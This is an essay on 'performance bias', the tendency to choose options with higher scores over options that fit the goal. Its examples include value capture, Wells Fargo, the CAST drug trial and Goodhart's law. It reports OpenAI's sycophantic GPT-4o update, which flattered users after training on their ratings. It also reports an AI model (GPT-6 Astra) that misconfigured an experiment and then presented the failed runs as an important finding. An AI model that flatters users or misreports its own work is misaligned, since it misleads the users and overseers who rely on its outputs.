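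Kahneman's respondents would correct their answers if someone pointed out the attribute substitution. Value capture is different because the person may already know about it. Nguyen counts cases in which people adopt the measure knowingly and willingly. People buy a step counter, for example, because they expect the number to motivate them, and they can be captured even while paying full attention.

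Nguyen therefore has to explain what is wrong with an arrangement that people have agreed to, and argues that the values they adopt may not suit them. People usually refine their aims through experience. Nguyen took up rock climbing and, like most beginners, tried to climb ever harder routes, which led to misery and dread. Looking for elegant routes and climbing them with control worked much better. A measure designed for a large institution has to be easy to count and the same for everybody, so it can't be adjusted to one person's experience. Someone who adopts it unchanged gains clarity and motivation but loses the chance to refine it. Nguyen accepts that this trade is sometimes worth making.

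The definition covers two conditions. In *wholesale capture*, the person's stated values change. The director would say that the clinic's aim is to have the most accurate software in the region, and a reminder about urgent patients would have little effect. In *application capture*, the stated values stay the same, but the measure determines how the person applies them. The director would agree that urgent patients come first, then cite the 96% as proof that the clinic was looking after them.

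Only the second director clearly shows performance bias. The first now wants accuracy for its own sake, and tool A is the right choice for that goal. The way the director came to want accuracy may deserve plenty of criticism, and the patients certainly have grounds for complaint, but the choice no longer conflicts with the director's goal. An experimenter who sees only that both directors bought A would miss this difference.

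Nguyen's evidence that capture is common comes largely from *Engines of Anxiety*, a study of American law school rankings by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before *US News and World Report* began ranking the schools, students often chose by reading about a school's mission, visiting it and thinking about what sort of lawyer they wanted to be. Afterwards, most seemed to want just the highest-ranked school that would take them. Nguyen doesn't say the same of the schools' administrators, who had to respond to the rankings whatever they personally valued, because a school that fell lost applicants and donations.

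The contrast is useful, but the evidence about students is weaker than it looks. Espeland and Sauder studied online discussions between applicants, and applicants who discuss rankings online may care about them more than others do. Employers also pay attention to the rankings, as Nguyen acknowledges, so an ambitious student has a practical reason to do so too. Nguyen's other example is meant to avoid this problem. The United Nations publishes a Human Development Index that ranks countries by quality of life, and warns in a long accompanying report that the ranking is a gross oversimplification. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, governments largely ignored the report and worked hard to improve their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it. But a government might want the prestige of a high rank without mistaking the rank for its citizens' quality of life.

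### Wells Fargo's cross-selling target

The American bank Wells Fargo is the usual example of surrogation in business. Its strategy was to build long-term relationships with customers, which it tracked by the number of products each customer held (cross-selling). The measure made some sense, since people who trust their bank may well add a mortgage to their current account. But branch staff had demanding sales targets, and many met them by opening accounts customers hadn't asked for. By the time authorities fined the bank $185 million in 2016, it had dismissed about 5,300 employees over the practice.

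The bank's managers may have surrogated, coming to understand a good relationship as one in which the customer bought more products. This is implausible for the branch staff. Someone who secretly opens an account in a customer's name knows that it isn't a sign of the customer's trust, so the staff could probably tell the measure from the goal. Their sales targets and the need to keep their jobs are enough to explain what they did.

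Surrogation is more plausible among senior managers, who could see the cross-selling figures but not the customers. They might have sincerely taken rising sales as a sign of deepening relationships. But they also benefited from good figures, so their enthusiasm for the target doesn't show what they believed. Better evidence would be whether they still treated the number as proof of customer loyalty in private, after learning about the false accounts, or in decisions that had no effect on their pay. The scandal alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and Bentley's experiment suggests that both may be partly right, since managers who first pushed cross-selling because it paid could have come to believe in it later.

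## Third explanation: a score is rewarded and easy to defend

People can understand a goal and still choose the score, as the Wells Fargo staff who opened false accounts probably did. According to the third explanation, the clinic director knows that tool B would find more urgent patients but buys tool A because the board rewards accuracy or because A is easier to defend if something goes wrong.

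If a missed case is as bad as ten false alarms, the extra harm from choosing A over B equals that of 210 false alarms. Suppose the director gets a bonus for each of A's six extra points of accuracy. The director will buy A if the bonus for each point matters more to them than the harm from 35 false alarms. The less they care about patients, the smaller that bonus needs to be.

Fear of blame can have the same effect as a bonus. If a patient dies, the board may ask a director who bought B why they passed over the more accurate product, whereas a director who bought A can reply that nothing else on offer scored higher.

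A director who mainly wants to keep the job has chosen well, like the purchasing clerk who follows instructions. But the choice is still biased if we judge it by the clinic's goal.

### Muller's case against metric fixation

The historian Jerry Z. Muller, who wrote *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), coined the term "metric fixation" and traces it to two beliefs. One is that organisations can and should replace professional judgment with standardised numbers that compare people's performance. The other is that the best way to motivate people is to reward or punish them according to those numbers. The reward may be money, but it can also be reputation, as with college rankings and surgeons' published success rates.

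Muller mainly objects that such rewards encourage gaming. If police officers are promoted for reducing major crime in their district, some will leave crimes unrecorded or record them as minor offences. Some surgeons improve their published results by refusing to operate on patients with complicated problems. Other people do nothing dishonest but neglect whatever the metric doesn't measure.

Rewarding short-term results can also discourage work that takes years to succeed. The intelligence analysts who found Osama bin Laden took years to do so, and a monthly measure of their productivity would have been zero until they found him.

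The surgeons' situation is the most like the clinic director's. A surgeon who turns away a difficult case presumably knows that the patient needs the operation, so he or she hasn't mistaken the success rate for good surgery. Muller's examples are good evidence that people will improve a score at the expense of the goal when their careers depend on the score. They don't show how often this happens, or how much worse off patients would be without published surgical results. Muller objects to replacing judgment with measurement, which still allows plenty of measurement.

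### Why competition turns proxies into targets

The organisations Muller describes could in principle stop rewarding the metric. Braganza (2022) argues in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* that the problem is much harder to escape, because any proxy used in a competition becomes a target for the competitors.

According to this argument, a society that wants good science has to decide which scientists to hire, and to rank them it has to place them on a single scale. The scale can only approximate the goal because the people who build it have limited time and money. For example, a journal has to accept or reject a study before anyone can find out whether other researchers can replicate it. Once jobs depend on publication records, scientists have a reason to improve their records, even in ways that add nothing to knowledge.

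Competition can have this effect even if nobody responds to the incentive. Braganza draws on a model by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath in which some research methods yield more publications because they are less rigorous. Scientists who happen to use these methods do better and pass them on to more students, so the methods spread without any scientist deciding to be less rigorous.

The same could happen with clinics. Suppose a health authority gives more money to clinics with more accurate software. Clinics that bought tool A expand, and their managers take their purchasing habits to other clinics. After some years, most clinics might use A, including some whose directors never thought about the extra money.

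Braganza's simulation adds people who care about the goal for its own sake. Their commitment can limit the drift towards the proxy, which would otherwise be complete. But competition limits how far they can act on that commitment, a condition Braganza calls *lock-in*. Lock-in would explain why universities still use the journal impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles, despite widespread dissatisfaction with it. A scientist who ignores the impact factor when others don't may lose a job to one of them.

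A simulation can show that these pressures are enough to produce lock-in, but not how strong they are in a real hospital or university. The claim about "any" proxy also needs qualifying, because a score becomes a target only to the extent that it affects who wins, and the damage depends on how easily competitors can raise it without serving the goal.

Fernández-Dols (2024) argues in *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies* that goals such as justice or health are too abstract and ambiguous for any single measure to capture. On this view, a proxy survives for as long as a social system is willing to keep up the illusion that the goal is being met, regardless of how accurately the proxy tracks the goal. This goes too far for the clinic, where anyone can count the missed patients. But it does suggest why a weak score can still be a good defence for the director, who needs only a score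 that the board has agreed to accept.

### Choosing what is easy to justify

People may favour a score even when they are spending their own money on themselves. *Lay Rationalism and Inconsistency between Predicted Experience and Decision* (Hsee, Zhang and colleagues, 2003) found that people were more likely to favour the option with the better economic value, technical figures or function when choosing than when predicting which option they would enjoy more. The paper concluded that decision-makers, though often thought of as impulsive, can be too "cold".

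*Lay scientism*, the part of lay rationalism that concerns scores, is a preference for "hard", objective attributes over "soft", subjective ones. *Choosing What Makes Us Happy (9)* (2009), a blog post summarising the idea, gives the example of two equally expensive audio systems. Most people would pick the one with the higher wattage, even though they would expect to enjoy the one with the richer sound more.

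Comparing choices with predictions separates what people know from what they do. The buyers' predictions suggest that they can see which option would serve them better, and that something about having to choose leads them to pick the other one. If they had forgotten that a stereo is for listening to, they should have favoured the higher wattage in their predictions too. One plausible explanation is that they want good reasons for their choice, and "it has 50 more watts" sounds like a better reason than "I liked the sound".

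However, the gap between choice and prediction does not prove that people are making a mistake. A buyer may want things from a stereo besides enjoyment, such as durability or a good resale price, and may take the wattage as a sign of them. Asking about enjoyment could also draw people's attention to the sound, just as asking for an answer in dollars makes them give more weight to dollar figures.

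*Justification Effects on Consumer Choice of Hedonic and Utilitarian Goods* provides more direct evidence that justification matters, from four experiments and field studies. People are more likely to buy something for pleasure when the situation leaves them room to justify it. They will also give up relatively more time for pleasurable goods and relatively more money for useful ones. One possible reason is that time has no obvious price, so people can more easily persuade themselves that they spent it well. But choosing between pleasure and usefulness is not quite the same as choosing between the option that fits the goal and the one with the better score. Finding urgent patients is clearly useful, so a director should have little trouble justifying it.

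Having to answer to other people also doesn't always push a chooser towards the score, because the effect depends on what those people know and value. A board that sees only "96%" and "90%" will find A easier to accept. A panel of emergency doctors who have read the whole table would probably be appalled by A, and a director who expected to face them would have good reason to buy B.

Employees who have to defend an AI system's decisions don't seem to treat its output as a sufficient defence. *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (Harvard Business Review, 2026) reports a multi-year field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, in which employees rarely passed AI outputs on to customers, managers or colleagues unchanged. This is some evidence against the idea that people choose a number to protect themselves from blame, though a field study of this kind can't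 show what the same employees would have done if they had answered to nobody.

### Paying people not to look

A director who expects to buy A for the bonus might prefer not to know how many patients it misses. The best test of whether rewards make people avoid information in this way is Alex Chan's lending experiment, in which people with a stake in repayment sought the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations.

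*Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment in which Chan recruited 2,512 people online to consider pairs of unemployed borrowers who each wanted $10,000 for living expenses. An AI rated one borrower's chance of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and fund both. Chan randomly assigned them either a fixed bonus of $0.50 or a bonus of $1.00 that depended on repayment (*Preference for Explainable AI*).

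Depending on the condition, participants always saw an explanation of the AI's prediction, never saw one, or could choose whether to see it. Of those who could choose, some received a hint that the AI might be using financial factors, and some a hint that it might be using demographic ones. Chan (2025) named the decisions to see the prediction and the explanation as the main outcomes in the study plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, before collecting any data.

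In Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants asked for the risk scores when they had the choice, but only about 45% asked for the explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were 8.8 percentage points more likely than the others to avoid the explanation. The gap was about 10 points in a condition that drew attention to checking the AI for unfairness.

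When Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether their phone number was odd or even, the difference between the two pay groups almost disappeared.

People on the repayment bonus had a reason to avoid the explanation. When it showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards treating the borrowers equally. Their beliefs about the AI's accuracy did not account for this change.

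Such avoidance is *wilful ignorance*, which means choosing not to learn something that would make it harder to do what one wants. It reveals more about motive than the lending decision alone, since people who avoid the explanation because it might reveal discrimination must care about discrimination at least enough for the knowledge to bother them. Someone who cared only about the dollar could have read the explanation and ignored it, and someone who had forgotten about fairness would have had no reason to avoid it. This is hard to explain by ease of comparison or surrogation.

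The effect is modest, though. More than half of the participants who had the choice declined the explanation, and the bonus changed that share by less than nine percentage points. Most of them would presumably have declined without the bonus too, perhaps because they weren't interested or wanted to finish.

Choosing not to know also didn't protect people from punishment by others. Chan let participants pay one cent for each dollar they took from the bonus of someone else who had made a selfish decision. Participants punished people on the repayment bonus who had accepted a biased recommendation, and the penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender mattered. People may have avoided the explanation because they wrongly expected others to excuse them, but it seems at least as likely that they were protecting their opinion of themselves.

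Chan's second experiment shows that people can neglect an explanation without any such motive. Participants saw a loan that the AI had labelled high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years, and stated what they would pay to learn whether that was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because they now knew to distrust the label if it was based on the employment gap. But the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers guided them through the reasoning.

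### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update had good test results, but OpenAI's own testers were uneasy about it. It turned out to be *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were aimed too much at pleasing the user. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

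OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this got through. Before a release, the company runs the model on sets of test questions and treats the results as a proxy for how useful the model is. It also gives the model to a small share of users and compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those of people using the existing version. Experienced staff also spend time talking to the model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks".

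The update generally did well on the test questions, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. The company considered holding the update back because of the testers' impressions alone, but launched it because the signals from users were positive. It finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

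OpenAI calls the launch "the wrong call" and has since promised to block releases over qualitative concerns even when the metrics look good. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) also thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and user trials over the vibe checks.

The favourable user results were weaker evidence than they seemed. The update's training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and the trial then judged the model partly by the same kind of rating. A model trained to get good ratings would probably get them in the trial too, whether or not its answers were good for users.

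Defensibility could explain the decision, but the other explanations fit about as well, and the company's account doesn't mention bonuses, competitors or fear of blame. A manager who delays a release because a few colleagues feel uneasy has more explaining to do than one who releases a model that users like. But user ratings are also easier to compare than a feeling that something is off. The staff may have slipped from asking whether the model was good for users to asking whether users liked it. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes an earlier statement in which the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which fits that reading. Or the staff may have trusted a kind of evidence that had usually been reliable.

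The company also wrote its account after a public embarrassment, when an honest misjudgment was the easiest thing to admit. Notes from the launch discussion would be better evidence of motive, especially if they showed what people expected to happen to them for recommending a delay.

Even the charge that OpenAI gave the scores too much weight rests partly on hindsight. The testers had not flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. By the standard Hullman and her co-authors propose, launching was right if it was the best decision given what the staff knew that week. A vague warning from experienced people was probably reason enough to test for longer, but the company's account doesn't settle whether it was.

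### Choices with no reward and no audience

Rewards and blame can't fully explain why people favour scores, because people do so even when neither is present. The participants who imagined booking a hotel earned nothing extra for choosing the higher rating and didn't have to justify their choice to a boss, yet changing which attribute was shown as a number shifted their choices by almost 19 points. Managers in the surrogation experiments favoured a measure even when nobody paid them for it.

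Time's *Swaying Shoppers* describes a towel experiment from Hsee's research on product specifications. People chose between two towels, one softer and the other better-looking, and 57% preferred the softer one. Another group first drew a circle for each towel, larger for the softer one, and estimated the circles' areas, and 83% of this group chose the softer towel. Nothing in the task as Time describes it rewarded them for picking the towel with the larger number. Drawing the circles may have mattered as much as the numbers, since it made people think about softness and not about looks.

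A defender of the third explanation could reply that people who have spent years giving reasons to parents, teachers and employers may look for a defensible choice even when choosing between two towels in private. This is close to what lay rationalism describes, but it makes the explanation very hard to disprove, because a defender can always claim that the person was imagining an audience, whatever the choice.

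Testing for an internal audience requires an independent way to identify who has the habit. Hsee and three co-authors published a scale in 2015 that might do this by measuring how far a person relies on reason or feelings when deciding. The Keller Center's *Using Reason versus Feelings to Guide Client Decisions* recommends the scale to estate agents. If an internal audience is at work, people who lean towards reason on this scale should follow scores more closely even in private, and a real audience should change their choices less than it changes other people's.

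## Fourth explanation: the score is often the best evidence available

Even with no bonus at stake and nobody to answer to, the clinic director might still buy the tool with the highest accuracy, and this may be good sense. The accuracy rate comes from testing the tool on 1,000 patients, whereas most of what a buyer hears about how well a tool would suit the clinic comes from a demonstration, a salesperson or a colleague who liked the product. Such impressions often rest on a handful of cases, and two people can leave the same demonstration with opposite ones.

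Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, note that algorithms generally outperform people at forecasting and at making the best decision for a specified goal. People often choose a human forecaster anyway, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) call *algorithm aversion*. Someone who overrules a good formula on a hunch gives the score too little weight, so telling everyone to trust scores less would make many choices worse. Even Manheim (2018), in a paper about how metrics go wrong, *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits metrics with improvements in business, medicine, public safety and education.

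But the advantage that Sunstein and Gaffe describe is for a specified goal, and an algorithm that is excellent at that goal can still be poor at whatever the goal leaves out.

### When the higher score should win

Let *b* be the expected gain in goal value for each extra unit of score, with fit held fixed. Let *d* be the expected loss from the higher-scoring option's known misfit. The higher-scoring option is the right choice when

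*b* × (score gap) > *d*.

Suppose the gap is 1 and *d* is 0.8. The higher-scoring option is the wrong choice if *b* is 0.5, because the extra score adds less value than the misfit takes away, but it is the right choice if *b* is 0.9. Two buyers who agree about the misfit can therefore both be right to choose differently if they have different evidence about what the score is worth.

The test gives the same answer for the clinic as the earlier calculation. Tool A makes 40 mistakes and tool B makes 100, so A's lead of six points means 60 fewer mistakes. If every mistake were a false alarm, that lead would be worth 60 units, or 10 per point. But A misses 30 more urgent patients, and each of them counts for *k* − 1 units more than a false alarm, so *d* is 30(*k* − 1). A is better when 60 > 30(*k* − 1), that is, when *k* is below 3. If a missed case is as bad as ten false alarms, *d* is 270, and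 A's better accuracy offsets only 60 of those units.

*b* holds fit fixed, which matters when the buyer already knows how well each tool fits. Suppose that, across all tools on the market, an extra point of score goes with 0.9 more goal value, but 0.4 of this arises only because careful developers make tools that both score well and suit clinics. A director who knows nothing about fit can use the full 0.9, because a high score is also evidence of good fit. A director who already knows how well each tool fits should use 0.5, because using 0.9 would count the 0.4 twice. If one tool scores 1 point higher but is known to lose 0.8 of goal value through worse fit, a director who uses 0.9 will wrongly choose it. A habit of following scores can therefore be sound for years and become a mistake once the buyer has good information about fit.

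Poor information about fit, by contrast, favors the higher-scoring tool. A director might leave a demonstration thinking that the tool's poor fit will reduce its value by 1.6. If only half of the problems people notice in demonstrations turn out to be real, the expected loss is 0.8. If only a quarter do, it is 0.4, and the higher-scoring tool is the better choice even when *b* is 0.5. Buyers who don't discount vivid impressions will pass over good products.

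In these terms, performance bias means acting as if *b* were larger than the evidence warrants. But estimating the *b* a person is using requires observing a series of their choices.

### Trusting a capable agent with different aims

The same trade-off arises when someone lets an AI system or another person make decisions for them. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) works out when it is rational to delegate to an agent whose aims differ from one's own. People already do this when they hire a financial adviser whose fees they would rather not pay. Whether it is rational depends on the agent's *accuracy* (how good its beliefs are), *value alignment* (how closely its aims match the person's) and *reach* (which problems and options it has access to).

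In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob can first find out one value that the box does not contain. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, his decisions would raise her average to 2.33. But opening the box is worth 4 more to him than to her half the time, and 3 less the other half, so he sometimes opens it when she would want it shut and sometimes leaves it shut when she would want it opened. With Bob deciding, Alice averages 1.92. She should keep the decision for herself, because his private interests lower her average by slightly more than the 0.33 his information could add.

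Delegating can be worthwhile when the agent has more options. In another example, Bob has the same beliefs and aims as Alice, but she finds only three kinds of box, while he finds those and two better kinds. If every kind is equally likely, Alice averages 0.67 a box on her own and Bob averages 1.90. He could keep 1 from every box as a fee and she would still gain by letting him choose. Having more options can also do harm, since some may be much worse.

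Delegating *every* decision requires far more. Even if the agent shares her aims, Alice must *totally trust* it, meaning that whenever she learns that it expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she comes to expect the same. If its aims may differ from hers, she must also agree with its preferences between actions once she knows what it believes and wants. Otherwise they will rank some pair of actions in opposite orders, and if the agent has to choose between those two, it will pick the one she thinks is worse.

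Someone can safely delegate a single kind of decision without such agreement. Imagine an overcautious forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 60% when rain is certain and at 40% when a dry day is certain. Alice knows only that rain is as likely as not. She will be offered a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't know yet. Whatever the price, she does at least as well by letting the forecaster decide. If the price is between 0.4 and 0.6, she does better, because the forecaster will buy only when it is going to rain. Yet they would disagree about some tickets. When rain is certain, the forecaster would refuse a ticket priced at 0.9, but Alice would want it if she had heard the forecast.

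A hospital that always buys the most accurate tool is, in effect, delegating every purchase to the accuracy ranking. This rule will sometimes pick the wrong tool unless the ranking always matches the order the hospital would want. It may still be a good rule, because Herrmann and colleagues also show that delegation can be rational when the agent does better on average over the decisions likely to come up. This is probably the best defence of habitually following scores, but it gives the director no reason to stick to the habit for tool A after reading that the tool misses 35 of 50 urgent patients.

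They model both parties as maximising expected utility, which neither people nor current AI systems do consistently. They argue that this makes their warning stronger, since it would be even harder to justify delegating everything to an agent whose aims and reasoning were unclear.

### Choosing from the top of a ranking

Buyers usually look at the top of the ranking, where a score that is a good guide to the whole market can be a poor one. In Manheim's example, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but among very tall people, the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest.

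Nine imaginary tools show why. Their true value to a clinic is 60, 70 or 80, and luck in testing lowers the score by 10, leaves it alone or raises it by 10. Each combination occurs once, which gives these scores:

| True value | Unlucky test | Neutral test | Lucky test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| 70 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| 80 | 70 | 80 | 90 |

The correlation between score and true value is 0.71 across all nine tools, but 0.50 among the three that score at least 80. A tool can score that high because it is good or because it was lucky, and the score alone doesn't show which. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines how the correlation among the highest-scoring options, such as the top 1%, changes as the cut-off becomes stricter. Depending on how the goal and the errors are distributed, the correlation can fall to nearly zero or become negative.

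A weaker correlation does not by itself make the higher-scoring option a worse choice. In the table, the two tools that score 80 have an average true value of 75, and the tool that scores 90 has a true value of 80. Ten more points of score predict five more points of true value, as they do further down the table, so *b* is 0.5 throughout. Scores across the whole field span 40 points, which corresponds to 20 points of true value, but the finalists' scores differ by at most 10, which corresponds to 5. A known misfit that lowers true value by 6 should therefore decide a choice between finalists, though it would hardly matter in a choice between the best tool and the worst.

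*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) reaches a similar result for normally distributed goals and errors. As buyers demand ever higher scores, the correlation between score and goal among the remaining options goes to zero, but the expected value of the goal keeps rising.

The result is much worse if a few errors are enormous. Suppose the makers of ten out of 1,000 AI tools trained them on the test's own questions. All ten score above 95 whatever their quality, and no other tool scores that high. The score is still a good guide to most of the tools, but anyone who buys the top-ranked one gets one of these ten and would probably have done better with a tool that scored 94. In that range of scores, *b* is negative. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* also models errors with a *heavy tail*, meaning that huge errors are not especially rare. With such errors, the expected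 value of the goal falls to zero, the lowest value the model allows, as the required score rises.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the effect of ordinary errors, like those in the table, *regressional Goodhart*. A buyer can correct for it by adjusting a high score towards the average, for example by treating a score of 80 as 75. The paper uses *extremal Goodhart* for cases in which the relationship between proxy and goal breaks down at the extremes. These are harder to anticipate, because a buyer who has seen only ordinary scores has no sign that the relationship will break down.

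### Drugs that improved the score and raised deaths

A score can also predict whether a goal will be met even if improving the score doesn't help meet it. People who have survived a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if they have frequent extra heartbeats. It was natural to hope that suppressing the extra beats with drugs would save lives, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. Patients first tried the drugs, which suppressed the extra beats in about 75% of them (1,727 people). The researchers then randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo.

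The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results after an average of ten months for two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

About 46 more of every 1,000 patients died on the two drugs than on placebo, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial. In the final count, reported in Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

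Treatment had succeeded by the score in every one of these patients before the comparison began. The mistake was to infer what a drug would do from a difference between people. Patients with fewer extra beats tended to live longer, but that didn't show that removing the beats would make anyone live longer. Manheim gives a less harmful example of this mistake. Students who sit at the front of a class usually get better grades, but a teacher who moves the weakest students to the front will not improve their grades much. When a choice changes the score itself, *b* has to measure how that change affects the goal. For these drugs *b* was negative, even though the difference between patients suggested it was positive.

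Doctors who prescribed the drugs before 1989 were not necessarily showing performance bias, because nobody yet knew whether they reduced the risk of sudden death. A doctor who read the report and kept prescribing them to similar patients because their heart recordings looked better would clearly be showing it.

The evidence against a score also applies only to some cases. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied CAST's findings too widely, to people with heart conditions the trial had not studied.

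### Two AI models with nearly the same score

Buyers of AI systems often have to rely on *benchmarks*, standard sets of test questions or tasks. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. It also gives models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the results by the standard it expects of employees. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on the index. But Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable scored 17 points higher than Astra on the work tasks, where Astra averaged 65%.

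A tie makes the score gap zero, so *b* doesn't matter and any known difference in fit should settle the choice. The result therefore shows that models with the same index score can differ widely at a particular job, not that following the index leads to the worse model. If a manager at Epoch had concluded from the index that the two models were interchangeable, they would have had an even chance of picking the one that was 17 points worse at the job.

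The previous month's results make the index look even less informative about this work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested the models' predecessors, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which were also close on the index. Both averaged 65%. So two models with similar index scores did equally well at the work in October, while two others with similar scores differed widely in November.

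Some buyers choosing among the October models also faced a real conflict choice. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led the overall index by 166 to 164, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164. A buyer who wanted a model to write software and chose the one with the higher overall score would have ignored a more relevant score from the same source.

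Hong and colleagues give several reasons why performance on benchmarks differs from performance on real work. Benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for them. Work at Epoch also requires judgment that may never be needed on a test with fixed answers. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

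The work tasks are a better guide for Epoch, but their percentages are scores too. Mantell and Stewart (2026) mention in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had only 11 tasks, so a couple of unusual results can change an average considerably. Hong and colleagues point out that Epoch would still reject or send back an output that meets 65% of the requirements. No model in the November test met the employee standard on any task. The 17 points might therefore matter a lot to someone who plans to correct the model's drafts, but not at all to someone who wants to use its work unchecked.

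### Goals the experimenter left out

In all these cases, somebody has to say what the goal is. People who seem to give a score the wrong weight may be pursuing something the experimenter didn't think to include.

Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes an experiment in which people chose between forecasting models that had the same average performance and would earn them the same amount on average. They were willing to pay more to upgrade to a model if it had a better chance of being exactly right. The extra payment was a waste if they only wanted to earn money, but it may have been sensible if they also wanted the satisfaction of a perfect forecast.

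This can be consistent. Suppose one weather forecaster is always 3 degrees out, and another is exactly right half the time and 6 degrees out the other half. Both have an average error of 3 degrees, but the second is better for anyone who finds a 6-degree error less than twice as bad as a 3-degree error. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, which reports nine studies with 4,820 participants, found that each further unit of error bothers most people less than the last, and that they choose the method they think most likely to give a near-perfect answer.

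In an unpredictable field, even the best algorithm is seldom exactly right. In studies of algorithm aversion, people became more likely to rely on their own predictions as uncertainty increased, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. They may have understood the algorithm's score but wanted a chance of being exactly right, which the average doesn't measure. This preference can harm other people. A manager who forecasts demand this way may enjoy being exactly right occasionally while the company pays to store unsold stock.

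Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, concludes from 16 further studies that researchers cannot infer what people believe from a prediction unless they know how people feel about errors of different sizes. In one of the paper's examples, a random number generator produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, with high numbers more common. The average is 3.2, the median is 4 and the most common result is 5. Someone who predicts 5 may know all this and want the best chance of being exactly right, or they may want to keep their average error small but overestimate how often 5 comes up.

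A director who buys tool A might likewise care only about the number of correct decisions. But if researchers can invent a goal after seeing each choice, nothing will ever count as a mistake, so a proposed goal needs independent evidence. Dietvorst has some, because people show the same preference for being right when they make predictions, rate errors and choose between models. It would help to ask the director, before showing the accuracy rates, how many false alarms are as bad as one missed emergency. A director who answers "ten" and then buys A can't easily claim to have cared only about the number of correct decisions.

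A hidden goal also can't explain why the format of the prices and ratings affected which hotel people chose, because both groups should have wanted much the same things from a hotel. The score was equally good evidence for both groups, since a rating of 5.0 means the same as five stars.

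## Do people notice when a high-scoring option does not serve the goal?

A clinic director who buys tool A may not have noticed how many urgent patients it misses, or may have understood the figure but given it too little weight. A clearer table would help in the first case but probably not in the second.

The four explanations differ on how likely people are to notice the mismatch. A director who buys A for a bonus knows about the missed patients, or suspects enough not to ask. A director who trusts accuracy because it has usually been reliable may never check anything else. Experiments with AI agents are useful for studying this because an agent can be very good at pursuing the wrong goal. People do badly in some of these experiments and well in others, and the difference seems to depend largely on how much of the mismatch they have to work out for themselves.

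### Working out what an agent is after

In the Ms. Pac-Man study by Towers and colleagues, even with the most helpful explanation, the video, people identified an agent's goal only 53% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Only 11 of the 100 participants got all four of their video questions right. In the 100 answers about the agent that was trying to lose a life, people were right 45 times and 21 times said that it was trying to survive.

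Some explanations misled people. One was an image that highlighted the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent's next move. For each of the four goals, the most common answer people gave after seeing this image was wrong.

With the video, confidence was a slightly useful guide to accuracy. "Very confident" answers were right 60.3% of the time and "unconfident" ones 31.2%. With a written description of the agent's next move, "very confident" answers were right only 20.8% of the time, though there were only 48 such answers.

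People did much better when a mismatch with the goal had an obvious sign. Another explanation listed an agent's expected rewards over its next 40 steps. Participants who saw it did little better than chance on three of the goals, but 50.5% of the time they spotted the agent whose goal was to lose a life, probably because it was the only one with negative expected rewards, which they could notice without understanding its strategy.

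The study had no attention checks, and several participants said the task or the explanations confused them, so the figures may understate what careful people can do. The results show that a misfit can be hard to notice. Because participants saw no scores and didn't choose any agents, the study couldn't test whether a high score makes a misfit harder to notice.

### Expecting an AI to choose as we would

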